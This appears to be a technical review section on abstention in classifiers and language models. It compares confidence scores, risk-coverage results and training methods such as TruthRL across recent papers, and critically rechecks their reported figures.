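In *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) minimise abstention subject to a separate error limit for each of two classes. They train one model per class to mark the inputs that could belong to that class. With a 5% limit, each model must mark at least 95% of the inputs in its class. The system abstains on inputs that both models mark. The table compares its abstention rate on test inputs, averaged over ten runs, with that of an earlier method by Lei (2014) under the same limits.

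| Task | Abstentions, Kalan and colleagues | Abstentions, Lei |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased spine | 25.9% | 35.0% |
| Two kinds of particle shower | 43.3% | 59.7% |
| Nasal or oral vowel | 44.8% | 56.1% |
| Two conditions of an electric motor | 1.7% | 28.3% |

The amount of coverage lost by imposing two limits therefore depends heavily on how well the inputs separate the classes. The comparison with Lei does not isolate this loss, because both methods had to meet both limits. The limits held only approximately. In the spine task, the error rates averaged 4.7% and 5.4%, with standard deviations of almost four percentage points between runs, since each test included only 93 patients. Kalan and colleagues prove that methods that make no random choices cannot avoid some slack of this kind. In the worst case, such a method would have to abstain on every input to stay strictly below both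 limits, even with access to the true distribution.

A 5% limit of this kind is also looser than a 5% limit on risk, because it applies to errors as a share of all inputs in a class, including those on which the system abstains. In the spine task, errors come to about 5% of all patients, but the system answers for only 74% of them, so about 7% of its answers are wrong. In the particle task, it answers 57% of the time, and about 8% of its answers are wrong.

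## Language models that answer or abstain

A language model writes its answer piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Coverage, risk and ideal coverage keep their meaning as long as each answer can be marked right or wrong. The confidence scores need rethinking, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. A language model can also abstain without a threshold, by writing "I don't know".

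### Scores for answers made of words

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording. Suppose someone asks when the Second World War ended, and the model gives 0.4 to "1945", 0.3 to "In 1945", 0.2 to "September 1945" and 0.1 to "1944". The most likely wording has a probability of 0.4, although the model gives the right year a total probability of 0.9. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the model only has to name a letter.

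Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, use four scores for free-form answers:

- **Token probability** is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long, but it doesn't combine different wordings.
- **P(True)** comes from a separate prompt that shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true. The score is the probability of "True" relative to "False".
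- **Semantic entropy** measures agreement. The model answers the question ten more times, a program groups the answers that mean the same, and the score is minus the entropy of the groups' shares.
- **A probe** is a small selector that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response.

A model can also state its confidence as a number when asked.

If nine of the ten extra answers in the example mean 1945, the entropy is 0.33. If they split evenly between two years, it is 0.69. If all ten agree, it is zero, even when all ten are wrong, so a mistake that the model repeats every time gets the highest confidence. Ten samples also allow only a limited number of entropy values, so many answers tie at zero.

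### Coverage beside the ideal

Stated confidence has the same problem with ties. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw 15 to 18 frames from each video and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. It answered 226 questions correctly, or 75.3%, which determines the ideal coverages in the table.

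| Threshold | Answers given | Errors | Risk | Coverage | Ideal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 292 | 66 | 22.6% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 18 | 9.4% | 63.7% | 83.2% |
| 0.83 | 189 | 17 | 9.0% | 63.0% | 82.8% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 1 | 1.9% | 17.3% | 76.8% |

The lowest threshold removed four wrong answers and no right ones, so its coverage matched the ideal. At a risk of 1.9%, the coverage gap is almost 60 percentage points. The model mostly stated round confidence values such as 0.7, 0.9 and 1, so moving from the second-last threshold to the last removes 137 answers at once. As a result, an operator with a 5% risk limit gets no more coverage than one with a 2% limit. The risk in the last row is uncertain because it is based on one error in 52 answers, and the true risk could be as high as 8.8% at 95% confidence.

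Ortiz then repeated the test with only six frames per video. At the threshold of 0.71, coverage fell to 53.7% and risk stayed at 9.3%. Ortiz regards this as a failure because the model lost about two thirds of its evidence while its average stated confidence fell by only about 3%. But confidence should follow the chance of being right, not the number of frames. The accuracy of the answers fell by about four points and average confidence by about three, and risk at the old threshold did not change.

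Token probabilities give the objection more support. In a separate run, Ortiz asked only for a letter and used six frames from the first half of each video. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of the chosen letter fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

The gaps are larger on harder questions. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. At every token, a small network uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the model stops and abstains, which saves the computation for the rest of the answer. The next table gives their results on olympiad mathematics. It also includes a result from Zhang and colleagues, who used semantic entropy as the score on trivia questions. The trivia model's accuracy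 is calculated from their published figures.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Risk | Coverage | Ideal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, olympiad mathematics | 43% | 9% | 10% | 47% |
| Phi-3, olympiad mathematics | 16% | 36% | 10% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 67% | 3.2% | 46% | 69% |

At the same 10% coverage, the best alternative that Davidov and colleagues tested had a risk of 25% with Qwen2.5 and 66% with Phi-3. Early stopping therefore ranks the questions much better than the alternatives, but still reaches less than half of the ideal coverage.

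Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, graded the trivia answers. Its grades matched human grades on 91% of 300 sampled outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it failed to credit a correct answer. The true risk is therefore probably lower than 3.2%, but this grader is too error-prone to measure coverage reliably at 1% risk, where a few grading errors can change the result.

### Larger models and noisier questions

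Rabanser and Papernot extended their study of the gap to Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The score was the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the first token of the answer. The last column gives the excess AURC divided by its value for a random score, as in Cattelan and Silva, to remove the effect of accuracy.

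| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Share of a random score's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| 12 billion | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| 4 billion | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| 12 billion | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap. Excess AURC is lower for the larger model, but the values in the last column are not. The larger model therefore ranked its answers no better than the smaller one, and its higher accuracy explains the whole improvement.

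They also split the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. For the smaller model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random score's excess AURC is at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the MSP was close to useless on the noisiest quarter. Label noise may be the reason, as Rabanser and Papernot suggest, but questions that are simply hard also produce disagreement.

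### A score that measured the wrong thing

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) introduces a system that checks scientific claims against written evidence. A language model splits each claim into conditions and marks some as critical. A smaller model then estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. Fixed rules turn these estimates into an answer, and the system's confidence is the largest difference between support and contradiction on any critical condition.

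They tested six language models and report that abstaining substantially reduced risk. On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, their own figures contradict this:

| Language model | Risk when answering everything | Risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Mistral Large | 62.5% | 66.3% |
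| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 65.6% |

Leaving out the least confident fifth of the answers raised the risk for all six. At the risks in the last column, ideal coverage is 100%. The way the system computes confidence may explain the increase in risk, because one clearly supported condition is enough for a high score even if the evidence doesn't cover another critical condition at all.

On their other dataset, SciFact, risk did fall, from about 60% to about 50% at 80% coverage. But when they switched off the evidence check, so that the system always answered "not enough information", its accuracy rose to 100%. Every claim in the test must therefore have had that label. Neither dataset supports their conclusion that deciding when to abstain matters more than choosing the model. The comparison is also a poor measure of the six models' own knowledge, since the smaller model judged the evidence in every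 case.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

When no operator sets a threshold, the model itself determines whether to answer. Kalai and others argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests push models towards guessing, because most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model assigns its best guess a probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so abstaining is never the better choice, however small p is.

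Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. If it guesses on those 30 instead of abstaining, its average score rises from 70 to 76, but it also makes 24 errors on average. A developer who chooses between the two versions by score will pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and others reviewed the tests behind popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gave even slight credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same criticism of eight widely cited tests. It adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which would also discourage models from expressing uncertainty.

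The obvious remedy is to penalize errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule with a confidence threshold τ stated in the prompt. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ and an abstention scores zero. As under Chow's cost rule, answering raises the expected score only if p is above a threshold, which here is τ. With τ = 0.85, the cautious model in the example scores 70 × 0.15, or 10.5, and the model that guesses scores 76 × 0.15 − 24 × 0.85, or −9.

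*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't provide p, the probability that its answer is correct. A model that assigns a p of 0.95 to some wrong answers will still give those answers under this rule.

Another remedy is to let the model guess but make it report its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to state a confidence q along with each answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If the reward is the outcome minus this penalty, the best q is p itself, and the expected reward is then

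p − p(1 − p) = p².

The model earns a higher reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right and by stating their probability truthfully. Damani and colleagues report that both accuracy and calibration improved. Training still rewards guessing, since the expected reward, p², is never negative, but the user can ignore answers with a low stated probability q.

### Training a model to abstain

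Several methods penalise wrong answers during training. TruthRL (Wei et al., 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention usually 0. Zhang and colleagues found that, at the same coverage, a model trained this way made fewer errors than the original model with an abstention threshold. They then asked whether the trained model had become better at recognising its errors or simply made fewer.

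The experiments used three fairly small open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models answered factual questions from memory, drawn from three collections: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. Each model was trained separately on each collection, with 5,000 or 10,000 questions. The test sets had 3,610, 9,011 and 11,313 questions, before removing any on which one of the methods produced unusable output.

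To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues compare each system with the original model when it answers everything. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate and c the coverage. Let D be the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Let A be the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, as a share of the answers given. Then

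risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c.

With a threshold on the original model, the answers don't change, so A is zero. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the formula gives these numbers per 1,000 questions at TruthRL's coverage of 72.7%:

| | Original model with semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors removed by 273 abstentions | 237 | 235 |
| Net errors removed by better answers | 0 | 45 |
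| Errors left among 727 answers | 161 | 118 |
| Risk | 22.1% | 16.2% |

TruthRL's abstentions removed slightly fewer errors than the threshold did. Its whole advantage came from answering 45 more questions correctly.

The other combinations of model and dataset gave similar results. Averaged over all nine, D was 84.3% for TruthRL. For thresholds on the original model, it was 59.5% with token probability, 74.8% with P(True) and 84.6% with semantic entropy. A was positive in all nine cases and averaged 5.1% for TruthRL. TruthRL therefore seems much better than a weak score at choosing when to abstain, but no better than a strong one. This matches the finding by Feng and others that the gains of classifiers trained to abstain came from better answers.

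The division has a weakness because D scores every abstention by the original model's answer. If the original model got a question wrong, and training taught the model the right answer but it still abstained, D would count the abstention as a success even though the model withheld a right answer. Nearly equal values of D therefore don't prove that the two systems are equally good at recognising their own errors.

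Zhang and colleagues ran a more direct test that avoids this problem. They trained the same models for accuracy alone, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and then set a threshold on a probe's score. They compared this with three methods of abstention training at matched coverage. R-Tuning teaches a model by example to say whether it is sure, and UCPO is a reinforcement learning variant that adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations.

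| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with a probe | Accuracy training with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A threshold on the untrained model already beats R-Tuning and UCPO. Accuracy training with a probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons across three settings of the abstention reward, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. This advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the difference was about five points. On the other two models, TruthRL's risk was 0.3 points lower on average. The experiment therefore supports the claim that separate training and selection can match TruthRL, but gives little support to the claim that they beat it.

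It also does not settle coverage at 1% risk, since most of these comparisons were at risks above 10%. Zhang and colleagues added a probe to Qwen3-8B after TruthRL training. At low coverage, this sometimes did better than accuracy training with a probe, though not on TriviaQA.

### Who controls the coverage

A threshold lets an operator choose any point on the risk-coverage curve, but a model trained to abstain has only one level of coverage. In principle, the developer could set that level through the reward for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores r. If the model has probability p of being correct, answering has the higher expected reward when 2p − 1 is greater than r, so p has to exceed (1 + r)/2. With r set to −0.5, 0 or 0.5, p has to exceed 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively.

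In practice, TruthRL's coverage hardly changed with the reward for abstaining. For Llama on Natural Questions, it was 74.2%, 77.5% and 75.5% at the three rewards. In eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than five points across the rewards. At the highest reward, a model that followed the rule would have a risk below 25%, but the average risk was 28.1%. In a test with Qwen2.5, coverage stayed near 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. It dropped abruptly when that reward rose to −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards.

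The accuracy training in this study scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so it rewards guessing in the way Kalai and others describe. But it did no harm when paired with a good external confidence score, because the threshold removed many of the guesses. The incentive matters more when users see every answer, or when the confidence score comes from the model itself. Accuracy training often made Llama's token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy much worse at ranking its answers, though a probe retrained on the new model kept most of its quality.

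### Abstention in recent models

Accuracy alone would not show that the newest models abstain at very different rates. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested several of them on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, half of which had no correct option. OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra abstained on 68.6% of the questions and was right on 54.0% of those it answered, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, abstained on 1.1% and was right on 29.1% of those it answered.

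But Astra also abstained on 63.0% of the questions that had a correct option. These figures imply that, of 1,000 questions, it answered about 185 of the 500 with a correct option and got about 170 of them right. It also chose an option on about 129 of the 500 that had none. Astra was therefore right on about 92% of the questions it answered that had a correct option, and most of its errors came from choosing an option when none was correct. A score for confidence in one option over the others might not detect such errors, because a wrong option can still be the best one available.

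Ideal coverage cannot be calculated for Astra, because nobody knows which of its withheld answers would have been right. It can be estimated for Sol, which answered almost every question. About 28.8% of Sol's responses were correct, so with a perfect ranking it could have answered at least 53% of the questions at Astra's risk of 46%, compared with the 31.4% that Astra answered. The test provides no confidence scores for Sol, so the coverage it could reach with a real threshold is unknown.

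Letting a model reason for longer can also turn abstentions into errors. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that can spend more or less effort on reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, the model gave wrong answers at high effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort. After training that included rewards for abstaining on questions it could not answer, the share was 12%. Accuracy on questions the developers had classified as known stayed about the same, so the model had not learned to abstain on everything. An operator who sets a threshold at one level of effort would still have to recheck it at another.
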